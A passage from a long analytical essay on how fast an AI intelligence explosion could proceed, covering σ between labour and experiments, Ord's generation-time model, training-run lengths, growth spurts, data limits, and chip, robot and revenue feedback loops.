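Full automation could immediately make progress much faster, even if the feedback loop then weakens. Davidson and Houlden guess that software progress would become eight times as fast at once. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to additional compute. If they are right on both points and the compute used for AI stopped growing, overall AI progress would become about four times as fast.

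The size of the jump depends heavily on σ. Suppose automation provides 1,000 times as much labour, the number of experiments stays fixed, and λ is 0.6 to allow for duplicated effort. Software progress would become about 28 times as fast if σ is 2, eight times if it is 1, four times if it is 0.83, 1.5 times if it is 0.5, and no faster if it is 0.

Chan and colleagues argue that the speed-up could be substantial, since AI progress would probably slow dramatically if a company's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That slowdown is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how much adding researchers would help. With σ at 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth would reduce research output by 82%, yet unlimited labour could only double it. With σ at 2, the same cut would reduce output by only 57%, and extra labour could raise it without limit. One would therefore expect a dramatic slowdown if labour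 and experiments were poor substitutes.

Forecasters also need to state the baseline for the jump. If full automation makes software progress eight times as fast as human-only research, but earlier AI had already made it four times as fast, the last step only doubles the pace. Earlier AI systems would also have used up some of the easier ideas. A model that goes directly from no automation to full automation will therefore make the change look more sudden than it is likely to be.

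### Which experiments would settle the matter

A takeoff could last months or decades, depending on the answers to two questions. The table below shows how long software would take to become 1,000 times as efficient after full automation. It assumes that efficiency would double in six months without automation, that automation provides 1,000 times as much labour, and that the number of chips stays fixed. λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r would be 1.2 if compute did not limit progress. The figures are approximate and are meant to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast.

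| σ | Number of useful experiments stays fixed | Better software makes useful experiments cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 1 | 15 months | 6 months |
| 0.83 | 6 years | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| 0 | 37 years | 3.7 years |

The shortest times are not credible, since a single large training run can already take longer than seven weeks. The longest are unrealistic too, because the supply of chips would not stay fixed for decades.

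Limited compute can also lengthen the interval from partial to full automation. In the earlier example, going from 20% to 100% automation takes eight years without AI's help, and 1.3 years with unlimited AI labour and fairly loose bottlenecks between tasks. If research also needs experiments, and their supply is fixed, the 1.3 years rise to 2.6 when σ between labour and experiments is 1, and to 4.6 when it is 0.5. If σ is 0, AI labour does not help and the interval still lasts eight years.

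Ho and Whitfill propose testing how much compute limits progress by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. A laboratory could do this with AI agents and vary their number as well, which would show which row of the table is closest to the truth. The number of agents would have to vary widely, because noise could easily hide the differences over a narrow range. With ten times the labour, research output is 3.2 times as high if σ is 1 and 2.8 times as high if it is 0.83. With 1,000 times the labour, the multiples are 32 and 10.

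The proposed scaling tests would help show which column is more plausible. Researchers would take algorithms that work well in small training runs and measure how well they work in large ones. If small tests reliably identified the best algorithms, and kept doing so as models improved, the shorter times in the right-hand column would be more plausible. But testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organisations could do it.

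Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effects of better data and better algorithms. If most past gains came from data, they would consider a software explosion less likely, and forecasts that rely on the software loop should predict a longer takeoff.

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how large a group can get before additional agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit rises. If it rose slowly, even the times in the upper rows of the table would be too short.

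Companies could provide some of the evidence without running new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI for research. With several years of these figures, researchers could replace Whitfill and Wu's assumed ratio with real ones and estimate σ again.

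## How long each turn of the loop takes

In the Jones equation, a better algorithm speeds up research as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, a laboratory usually has to train a new model with the algorithm, test it and put it to work before research gets faster. Ord calls the time for one full turn of this loop the generation time, a term he took from the study of populations, nuclear chain reactions and diseases. In an epidemic, it is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes.

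All feedback has some delay. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that a smooth curve describes the rise well. In AI development a step can last months or years, and a whole takeoff might consist of only a few steps.

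### Growth without delays

The early mathematical models of an intelligence explosion left these delays out. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that this rate would rise in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. His model starts when the artificial ones match the human ones, and assumes that people buy more machines every year. If a year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole profession, his equations reach infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending they take 11 years, and with a hundredth 21.5. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are no longer valid. He predicted only that the artificial scientific community would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years.

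The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce an infinity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) models a loop in which computers produce new knowledge and knowledge makes computers faster. If computer speed rises in proportion to total knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, growth becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) gives a case in between, in which a quantity x grows at the rate x × (1 + log x). Its exponent then grows exponentially, so x grows far faster than an ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. Squaring the factor in brackets produces a singularity again.

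In smooth equations like these, a small change in the strength of the feedback can therefore determine whether there is a singularity. But in all of them, each improvement speeds up the next immediately, much as a bank account might add interest at every instant instead of once a year. This makes only a modest difference to exponential growth, but it can turn a finite result into an infinite one when growth is faster than exponential.

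### Ord's model in steps

Ord replaces the smooth curve with a staircase. If A is the capability of the AI system after some number of turns, and f(A) is the gain that a system of that capability produces, then:

capability after the next turn = A + f(A)

If each turn takes a year and adds the square of the current capability, a capability that starts at 2 rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after four years. If capability instead grows continuously, at a yearly rate equal to its square, it reaches infinity after six months, before the first year-long turn would have ended.

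No choice of f can produce a singularity if the generation time is fixed. By any given date the loop has completed only finitely many turns, and each turn has added a finite amount, so the total is finite. The argument also covers turns of varying length, as long as none is shorter than some fixed positive minimum.

A singularity requires infinitely many turns in a finite time. Ord proves that it happens exactly when two conditions both hold:

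- Generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Turns of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years. Turns of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also get ever shorter, but their total grows without limit. Ord calls this the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about dividing a journey into endless steps.
- The gains must add up to an unlimited total. They may get smaller, as long as they don't shrink so fast that capability approaches a ceiling. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough.

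A system that fails one condition has no singularity, however far it exceeds the other. Ord gives the example of a system that multiplies its capability A by 2 to the power A every turn, with turns that last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It grows extremely fast but has no singularity. Another system adds only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to its capability, but it does have a singularity because its turns shrink very slightly faster than the first system's.

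### Why doubling time can mislead

Most forecasts use doubling time, which combines the length of a turn with the size of its gain. A one-year turn that brings two doublings has a doubling time of six months. If the next turn brings four doublings and the one after that eight, the doubling time falls to three months and then to six weeks, even though every turn still takes a year. A shrinking doubling time means that growth is faster than exponential, but it isn't enough to determine whether there will be a singularity.

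The time between model releases can also be a misleading measure of how long each turn of the loop takes. If a company starts a new three-month training run every month, it can release a model every month. But the AI systems that help design each run must finish training before it starts, so each turn still takes at least three months.

### Solomonoff's series with a floor

In Hutter's and Ord's version of Solomonoff's argument, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. They meet both of Ord's conditions, but they would fail the first if turns of the loop had a minimum length.

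Suppose no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years as before, and the next six take 0.25 years each, for a total of 5.25 years. From the fourth doubling onwards, speed grows 16-fold a year. Neither Solomonoff nor Ord worked out this case. The table extends it to other minimum lengths.

| Shortest possible doubling | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings | Eventual growth per year |
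|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | No limit |
| 1 month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years | 4,096-fold |
| 3 months | 5.3 years | 7.8 years | 16-fold |
| 6 months | 7.0 years | 12.0 years | 4-fold |

With a floor of three months per doubling, the first four doublings arrive exactly when they would without one. The next 16 take four years, whereas without the floor they would all fit into three months. A smooth model may therefore describe the start of an acceleration reasonably well but still put far too much progress into its last few weeks.

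Ord thinks a minimum turn length is particularly likely. If each turn improves AI by a constant proportion, he expects growth to speed up while automation shortens the turns, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once they reach that minimum. Growth would slow later, as AI approached some upper limit.

### What sets the floor

The best-documented delay is the training run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) put the length of a leading run at about three months, and the gap between leading models at one to two years. Epoch AI studied 38 language models that were among the five largest when they came out, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It forecast that runs would reach a limit of about nine months around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025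 to September 2029. If that trend has held, a leading run in late 2026 takes roughly seven months, more than twice Forethought's figure.

Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* argues that a training run is worth continuing for at most about nine months. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year and the computing power a dollar buys growing 35% a year, g is about 1.4 a year, so the best length is 8.6 months.

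The same formula implies that training runs should become much shorter during a takeoff. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and hardware kept improving at its present rate, the best length for a run would be about a month. This is only a rough guide, because *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that the lengths of past runs did not support Epoch AI's account of how developers choose them, although nearly all of the account's upper limits held. Shorter runs are still plausible, because developers would have little reason to spend nine months training a model that will be out of date after two.

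Training is also only one part of a turn. Suppose a new generation takes 15 months, of which 11 go to research, three to training and one to testing. If AI makes the research ten times faster and changes nothing else, the turn still takes about five months. Even if the research took no time, the turn would take four. A laboratory can offset part of the delay by doing some research on the next model while the current one trains, but it can't use the current model, which would be its best AI researcher, until that training is over.

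The research part may shrink less than this example assumes, because experiments can be slow. If an improvement's benefit appears only late in a large run, a laboratory needs much of one run to discover it and then another run to use it.

The time needed for testing is harder to estimate. AI could write and score most tests quickly, but a test of how a system behaves over a month of continuous work takes a month, unless the system works faster. Deployment need not take long, because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it to the public. Governments could also deliberately set a minimum length for a turn. Ord lists enforced pauses at certain levels of capability among the possible restrictions on AI that improves AI. If a law required three months of tests before a company could use a new model even internally, any turn that relied on a new model would take at least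 three months.

### Ways to shorten a turn

The quickest improvements don't require a new model. Developers can change the instructions a model receives, give it better tools, make it cheaper to run, or train it a little further. The gains can be large. Eth and Davidson, also writing for Forethought, cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved a model in a particular area as much as five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as 100 times would.

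Ord doubts that such fast loops could sustain an explosion on their own. An agent might redesign its own tools within seconds, but the model that uses them stays the same, and he expects the gains to run out quickly. Further training changes the model itself, so it probably allows more improvement. Nobody knows how much more, and the generation time depends heavily on it. If a laboratory can take one model through many rounds of improvement, a turn might last weeks. If each model soon reaches a limit that only a new large training run can raise, a turn lasts as long as that run and the work around it.

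Laboratories could also make the large runs shorter. Eth and Davidson imagine a laboratory whose training runs take two months, and suppose that better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The laboratory could use a factor of 10 to train a more capable model and the remaining factor of 3 to finish in 20 days. They argue that if each run were somewhat shorter than the last, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

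Forethought estimates that this would lengthen the acceleration by only about 20% on its central assumptions, under which software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of research doubles. The laboratory has to use one more doubling to halve the length of the training run, so the pace of the whole loop doubles after six doublings instead of five. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, the laboratory would need two, and the acceleration would take twice as long.

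The delay is much longer if full automation arrives before laboratories have shortened their runs. Forethought simulated this case with software that initially doubles in efficiency roughly every month. The table shows the number of months from full automation until the simulated capability becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
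|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought concludes that if the first training run takes 100 days, an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless laboratories find large improvements that need no retraining. It calls the work a rough research note.

The simulation could still be too fast, because it retrains the AI continuously, and each bit of extra training immediately makes the automated researchers slightly more productive. This allows it to reach infinity even with retraining. In Ord's terms, it has a slower loop but no generation time. If a laboratory had to complete each training run before using the result, progress would come in steps, and the last part of the acceleration would take longer than the table suggests.

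Forethought assumes that a laboratory can still use all its chips efficiently when a training run takes half as long. That assumption will fail at some point, because many calculations in training have to happen one after another. Ord expects run lengths to reach a minimum, as he does for every other part of the loop. So Forethought's conclusion that retraining won't stop progress from accelerating is convincing for the first few times runs are shortened, but much less convincing if they must keep getting shorter indefinitely.

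### Delays outside software

The software loop is still the quickest. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, compare its three months with many months for improvements in chip design and years for new chip factories. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but making enough of the new chips to matter takes far longer. They estimate from Nvidia's sales growth that producing as many chips as already exist takes about 12 months. Epoch AI has since found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Steady growth at that rate would shorten the estimate to about nine months.

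In two years, a loop with a three-month delay can complete eight turns, and one with a one-year delay can complete two. A factory that takes three years to build contributes nothing in that time. To make AI 1,000 times as efficient within the two years, the three-month loop would have to improve efficiency about 2.4-fold per turn, and the one-year loop about 32-fold.

Davidson and colleagues expect developers to use the improvements with the shortest delays first, then slower ones as those run out. If they are right, the average generation time, which must get shorter for a singularity to happen, could eventually get longer during a takeoff, even while AI shortened each delay.

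### Short takeoffs without a singularity

Ord's proof rules out a literal singularity, which hardly anybody expected, but growth can still be faster than exponential even if the generation time never changes. Suppose every turn takes three months, and the first multiplies efficiency by 2, the second by 3, the third by 4 and so on. Efficiency rises 120-fold in the first year and about 3,000-fold in the second. This growth never reaches a singularity, but to anybody outside the laboratory it would be a very sudden takeoff.

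Ord points out that progress doesn't have to keep accelerating to be dangerous, since a single large jump in speed could be enough. According to a summary by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said in July 2026 that AI improving itself would "probably" not cause an intelligence explosion. That judgment is broader than his theorem and doesn't follow from it.

A singularity on a particular measure might not mean much either. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. This becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, which is impressive but not impossible. Time horizons behave in much the same way. A model with an infinite time horizon would complete that kind of task every time, but might still be worse than people at learning new skills.

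The theorem also limits what a forecaster can infer from a few months of data. Suppose AI's capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would increase about 310-fold in the first year but would never become infinite. Under many economic models, however, the same three months of data would indicate an approaching singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for large training runs and the reinforcement learning that follows them.

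Such reports would help forecast takeoff length, because a takeoff must last at least as long as the number of generations it needs multiplied by the shortest possible generation time. If going from partial to full automation takes five turns, the interval lasts at least five years with one-year turns, 15 months with three-month turns, and five months with one-month turns. Ord's theorem does not give the number of turns needed. If a single new model could do most of the research tasks that its predecessor could not, the takeoff could be short even with a long generation time.

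## Why an acceleration could fade or stay narrow

A software feedback loop can speed itself up for a time and then become too weak to continue doing so. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". While it lasts, progress accelerates just as it would at the start of an intelligence explosion, so a forecaster who extrapolated from it might wrongly predict a short takeoff.

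Any acceleration must end as software approaches its limits, but bottlenecks could end it much sooner. Cunningham and Whitfill list several possible bottlenecks in their note for METR, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Progress on one component

Suppose that training a model to a given level takes 100 units of computing power, 90 for one process and 10 for another, and that AI helps researchers improve only the first. If the first process becomes ten times as efficient, it needs 9 units and the total falls to 19. If it becomes 100 times as efficient, the total is 10.9. No further improvement to the first process can bring the total below 10.

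Cunningham and colleagues write this as:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI does not improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the one it does. Since efficiency is the inverse of computing power, the formula adds the computing power needed for each process. It works like Amdahl's law, applied to the computing power needed to train a model instead of researchers' time.

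The formula also implies that a 1% gain in A₂ raises overall efficiency by 1% times the process's current share of the total cost. In the example, the increase is 0.9% at the start, 0.47% once A₂ has risen tenfold and 0.08% once it has risen 100-fold.

The table shows the feedback loop in this example, assuming that ideas for improving A₂ become harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 0.5) and that research effort on A₂ grows in proportion to overall efficiency, with no duplicated work (λ = 1). If AI improved both processes equally, r would be 2 and each doubling of overall efficiency would take about 71% as long as the one before.

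| Rise in A₂ | Computing power needed | Rise in overall efficiency | Growth rate of overall efficiency (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | None | 1 |
| 3-fold | 40 | 2.5-fold | 1.20 |
| 10-fold | 19 | 5.3-fold | 0.88 |
| 100-fold | 10.9 | 9.2-fold | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 10-fold | 0 |

Progress speeds up by only a fifth before it slows. The second doubling of overall efficiency takes 94% as long as the first, the third takes 1.6 times as long as the first, and a fourth is impossible.

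The acceleration can resume if AI starts to help with the neglected process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can check results cheaply, such as in making a finished model cheaper to run, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test. A takeoff might therefore consist of several spurts, each ending when AI reaches a process it cannot yet improve. Its length would depend mostly on the slow periods between spurts, when people work on that process at their own pace.

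### Components near their limits

A spurt can also end because a component has little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. If a kernel uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect replacement could be only twice as fast.

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a doubling equals about seven and a half months of progress. Suppose AI doubled a laboratory's efficiency in a week by rewriting all of its kernels perfectly. Progress that week would be more than 30 times as fast as usual, but the kernels could contribute nothing more. A measurement of the pace is therefore much more useful with a list of which components improved and how much each could still improve.

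Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have just as far to go. Davidson and Houlden used the human brain as a reference point to estimate the limit on all software improvements combined. They put it 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research. Matching the brain's learning efficiency accounts for the first 2 to 6 of these, and surpassing it accounts for another 4 to 10.

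Davidson and Houlden got the second figure by listing ways in which an ideal system could learn more efficiently than a person, guessing a range for each and multiplying the guesses. For example, the brain receives too little data for its size, and only a small part of what people experience is relevant to their work. Better data might make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might multiply that by another 3 to 30. The high guesses originally came to 12 factors of ten. They lowered this to 10 factors of ten because the total seemed extreme and they might have counted some gains twice.

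A reader on the forum LessWrong then found that the high guesses added up to 14. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the 10, which makes the downward adjustment much larger than he and Houlden had intended. Another reader asked why the range for fundamental improvements stopped at 30 rather than 300 or three million. Davidson conceded that this part was "especially ungrounded". The guesses came from people with relevant expertise, and others reviewed the results.

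Davidson and Houlden's main historical argument against a much higher limit was that Epoch AI had found no efficiency gain much larger than 100-fold at a fixed level of ability. The 700-fold gain for GPT-2 has since weakened that argument. Davidson also accepted a reader's more basic objection that Epoch AI measured how much less computing power developers needed to match an old model, whereas a takeoff depends on how much better a model they can train with the same computing power.

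One reader also offered a precedent from outside software, noting that the cost of transistors fell by a factor of about 100 million between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that early transistors were far worse than anything evolution had produced, so they had more room to improve. He roughly estimated that, under known physical limits, ordinary computers could perform about 600,000 times as many operations per unit of energy as the brain does. But those limits apply to hardware and do not determine how few operations a good learning algorithm needs.

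The range is therefore closer to a collection of informed guesses than to a measurement. This uncertainty affects the eventual size of an acceleration more than its early part. If r starts at their median of 1.2, progress in their model begins to slow after a 10-fold improvement when the limit is 6 factors of ten away, and after a 460-fold improvement when it is 16 away. When Davidson raised the top of the range beyond the brain from 10 to 16, the chance of making three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of making ten years of progress in one year rose noticeably.

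A fixed supply of chips could impose a lower ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if the training run is large enough to use them. With training compute T and algorithms of quality A, capability is T times the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing. They suggest the real ceiling might be less strict, because developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale only because they expected their training runs to grow. If the number of chips stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit smaller runs.

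### Narrow and broad abilities

Faster algorithmic progress does not necessarily make AI better at everything. The software loop requires only the abilities that help improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow", as opposed to the "broad" abilities that matter for the rest of the economy. In a narrow acceleration, algorithms improve ever faster, but progress in broad abilities does not speed up.

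AI's broad abilities could improve more and more slowly even while algorithmic efficiency grows faster and faster. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three quarters as long as the one before but adds only half as much to broad abilities. If the first doubling takes eight months and adds 10%, the second takes six months and adds 5%, and the third takes four and a half months and adds 2.5%. Broad abilities then improve by 1.25% a month during the first doubling but by only about 0.56% a month during the third.

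Some results are harder to check than others, which is one reason to expect such a gap. A program that optimises code can run each version, time it and keep the fastest, perhaps thousands of times a day. Someone testing whether a new drug prolongs life has to wait to see how long patients live. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole rather than with automatic tests. Still, Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration might include much of mathematics and programming, as well as the optimisation of algorithms.

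AI can also run out of easy gains in work that is simple to check. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that each further 1% gain in speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a similar pattern across many tasks. Agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all, so extra spending soon stops helping.

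This is a good reason to doubt that extra copies of the same model can sustain an acceleration alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that a succession of better models could. METR (2026) sees some reason to think that new models typically reach scores their predecessors could hardly have reached, however much was spent on them. If so, each model raises the limit, and progress may come in bursts, one with each new model. The NanoGPT evidence is also limited, since the published curve for agents comes from a single run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* also points out that the study measured AI working alone, whereas researchers usually work with AI. People who steered the agents towards promising ideas might get much more out of the same budget.

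A narrow acceleration could also become a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that works only on raising its benchmark scores and discovers an algorithm that can learn from very few examples, even while in use. Such an algorithm would help most in fields where examples are scarce, which a narrow acceleration would otherwise leave behind.

### Data and models that learn from their own attempts

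A shortage of data could keep an acceleration narrow or stop it. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast by Villalobos and colleagues (2024) that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Expert demonstrations are also limited, because people may struggle to show an AI system how to do something better than any person can.

Davidson and Houlden's model largely leaves this problem out. It counts better data as part of software, so adding AI researchers automatically produces more progress on data. A reader objected that much recent progress came from training runs becoming large enough to use text that already existed, and that no number of researchers could find another internet's worth of text. Davidson agreed that data was one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most thinking about intelligence explosions. But he argued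 that internet text is poorly suited to teaching practical skills, so a large AI workforce might do much better by writing material for the skills AI systems lack.

Models can already produce some of their own training data by attempting problems, and developers then reinforce whatever led to correct answers. Nobody has to write the solutions, so the amount of useful data can grow with available computing power. As models improve, they can move on to harder problems.

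The method needs a reliable check and at least an occasional success, and neither is always available. A model that fails every attempt at a problem has no correct answer to learn from, so somebody has to find easier problems that lead up to the hard one. If the check is flawed, training rewards wrong answers that pass it. According to Chan and colleagues, AI research meets both conditions unusually well because agents can quickly test whether a change speeds up their own progress. In biology, advances may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive experiments. If each experiment takes a month, a laboratory can run many at once but can use the results to plan new ones only 12 times a year.

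Researchers disagree about how much past progress depended on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's 2025 claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". They also cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case data should not become a bottleneck. If Millidge is right, the kind of data matters a great deal. Filtering bad text out of a training set seems to be a one-time gain that could speed up progress temporarily. The problems and practice environments that developers use in later training could be a more lasting source of gains, especially if AI learns to design them. The case that data won't be a bottleneck is fairly strong for work that a program can check, but mostly a hope for other work.

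### Choosing an endpoint when progress is uneven

The more uneven AI's progress is, the more the length of a takeoff depends on which milestone is chosen as its end. Suppose a takeoff starts when 20% of AI research is automated. From then, AI needs one year to take over all the research tasks whose results a program can check, three years to take over all of AI research, and eight years to match people at every cognitive task in the economy. The takeoff would last one, three or eight years.

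Fast progress at the first stage is weak evidence of fast progress at the second. Some AI research has slow feedback, such as choosing which new architecture to test in a training run that lasts months. If AI improved only at tasks that can be checked quickly, it could optimise code far better than any person and still not fully automate AI research. A forecaster who extrapolated from automatically scored benchmarks would then predict too short an interval between the two stages.

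A growth spurt can even cause some measures of AI's contribution to fall. Forethought's transition ends when extra AI labour speeds up progress nine tenths as much as extra human labour. Suppose that, in the earlier example, AI works only on the first process and people only on the second, and that extra labour improves either one equally easily. At the start, extra AI labour adds nine times as much as extra human labour, so the transition is already over. Once the first process is 100 times as efficient, extra AI labour adds only about an eleventh as much, which is below the point where the transition begins. This happens because the work AI can do has become less valuable, even though its abilities have not declined.

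The best endpoint for a takeoff forecast depends on its purpose. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. That time could help a government prepare for the automation of most office work, but not for AI-driven cyberattacks. A government preparing for cyberattacks should measure to the point where AI surpasses the best human hackers, even if that comes years before AI can do everything else.

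## Chips and money: the slower loops outside software

If a software loop slows because the number of chips is fixed, better chips or more of them can speed it up again. AI can contribute by designing better chips, helping to build more of them, or earning the money that pays for them. These loops are slower than the software loop, so they matter most when a takeoff lasts for years.

### Better chips

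AI would improve chips by taking over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. AI systems might simulate thousands of circuit designs and send the best one to a factory for a trial batch. After testing the batch and correcting the design, the company would start mass production. AI developers would use the new chips to train better models and run more copies of them, and those models would work on the next design.

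The delay depends on what AI improves. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but a better ASML machine takes longer to have an effect because it must first be built and installed. Discoveries in materials science can take longer still, as Davidson and colleagues note in their work for Forethought. Making enough new chips to match the existing stock then takes about another nine to 12 months, although a leading laboratory could equip its largest training run sooner by buying a bigger share of the output.

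AI will probably take over this work later than software research, partly because specialists pass much of the knowledge to one another without writing it down. Many experiments also need real materials in a factory, so a program cannot score an attempt within seconds.

Past returns to chip research have been very high. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. That is about 4.2 doublings of investment and 20 of computing power, or nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment. The article describes this as a fivefold gain per doubling of investment, but its figures imply a gain of about 27-fold.

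In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson and colleagues also start from an r of about 5 for chip research and adjust it in steps. They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, which lowers r to 3 if AI adds only thinking. Besides increasing the number of AI researchers, better chips allow larger training runs that make each one more capable, and this might double r to 6. The estimate then drops to 4 because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Some experts believe the present type of chip is close to its physical limits, which would lower r further, but Davidson and colleagues still think r is comfortably above 1.

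They nevertheless put the chance that this loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at only about 65%. They estimate that the current type of chip could become about 100 times better, and that a million-fold improvement would require technology close to a basic physical limit on energy use. Their caution seems right, because returns from the decades when transistors kept shrinking may be a poor guide to returns from research on whatever replaces them.

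### More chips

In the chip production loop, AI-controlled robots would mine and transport raw materials, then build and run chip factories. Developers could use the additional chips to train and run better AI, which would design better robots to build still more factories. This loop has the longest delay because a new chip factory takes years to build. Robots might first speed up the final assembly of a factory, while the machines that make its equipment would still take much longer to build.

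Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so output doubles when inputs double. This gives an r of exactly 1, and growth is exponential. If more robots also lead to better robots, r rises above 1 and growth accelerates. Scarce raw materials could push r below 1, but Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. They give this loop about an 80% chance of sustaining an acceleration.

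80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI result in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each make the economy grow by 30% a year, doubling it every 2.6 years. It also suggests that car factories, which now make about 90 million cars a year, could instead make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year.

All of this depends on robots being able to do nearly every job in the supply chain. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, a shortage of workers could limit the rest, as it can in partly automated research. The 80% is therefore a judgment about what would happen after robots had taken over these jobs. Robotics has so far advanced more slowly than other kinds of AI.

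### Money

In the economic loop, a better model attracts more customers, and its developer spends the extra revenue on chips, staff and data, such as problems and worked answers written by experts. The developer uses these to make a still better model, which earns more. This loop can run without AI doing any research or building anything. A company can hire people, buy data or rent existing chips within months. A new data centre usually takes a year or more, and increasing the supply of chips can take several years if the world's chip factories are already full.

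Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can work inside a single company, long before AI visibly affects the whole economy. They distinguish two effects of the money. It buys larger training runs and more data, which make models more capable even if nobody finds a better algorithm. It also buys more experimental and inference compute, which helps researchers find better algorithms.

The direct effect could in principle sustain an acceleration by itself. Suppose a developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on training compute and data. If 10% more of both led to models that earned 12% more revenue, the next round of spending would grow by 12%, and the one after that by more. If revenue rose by only 8%, growth would slow. Cunningham and colleagues assume that investment rises in step with revenue or output, but the loop would be weaker for a company whose running costs grew faster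 than its revenue.

### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

Davidson and colleagues use these loops to distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs AI to improve chips, but the chips can still be made in existing kinds of factories. A "full-stack" explosion needs AI and robots to take over the whole production chain, including the factories.

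| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months to make enough new chips | 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | About 5 factors of ten on Earth |

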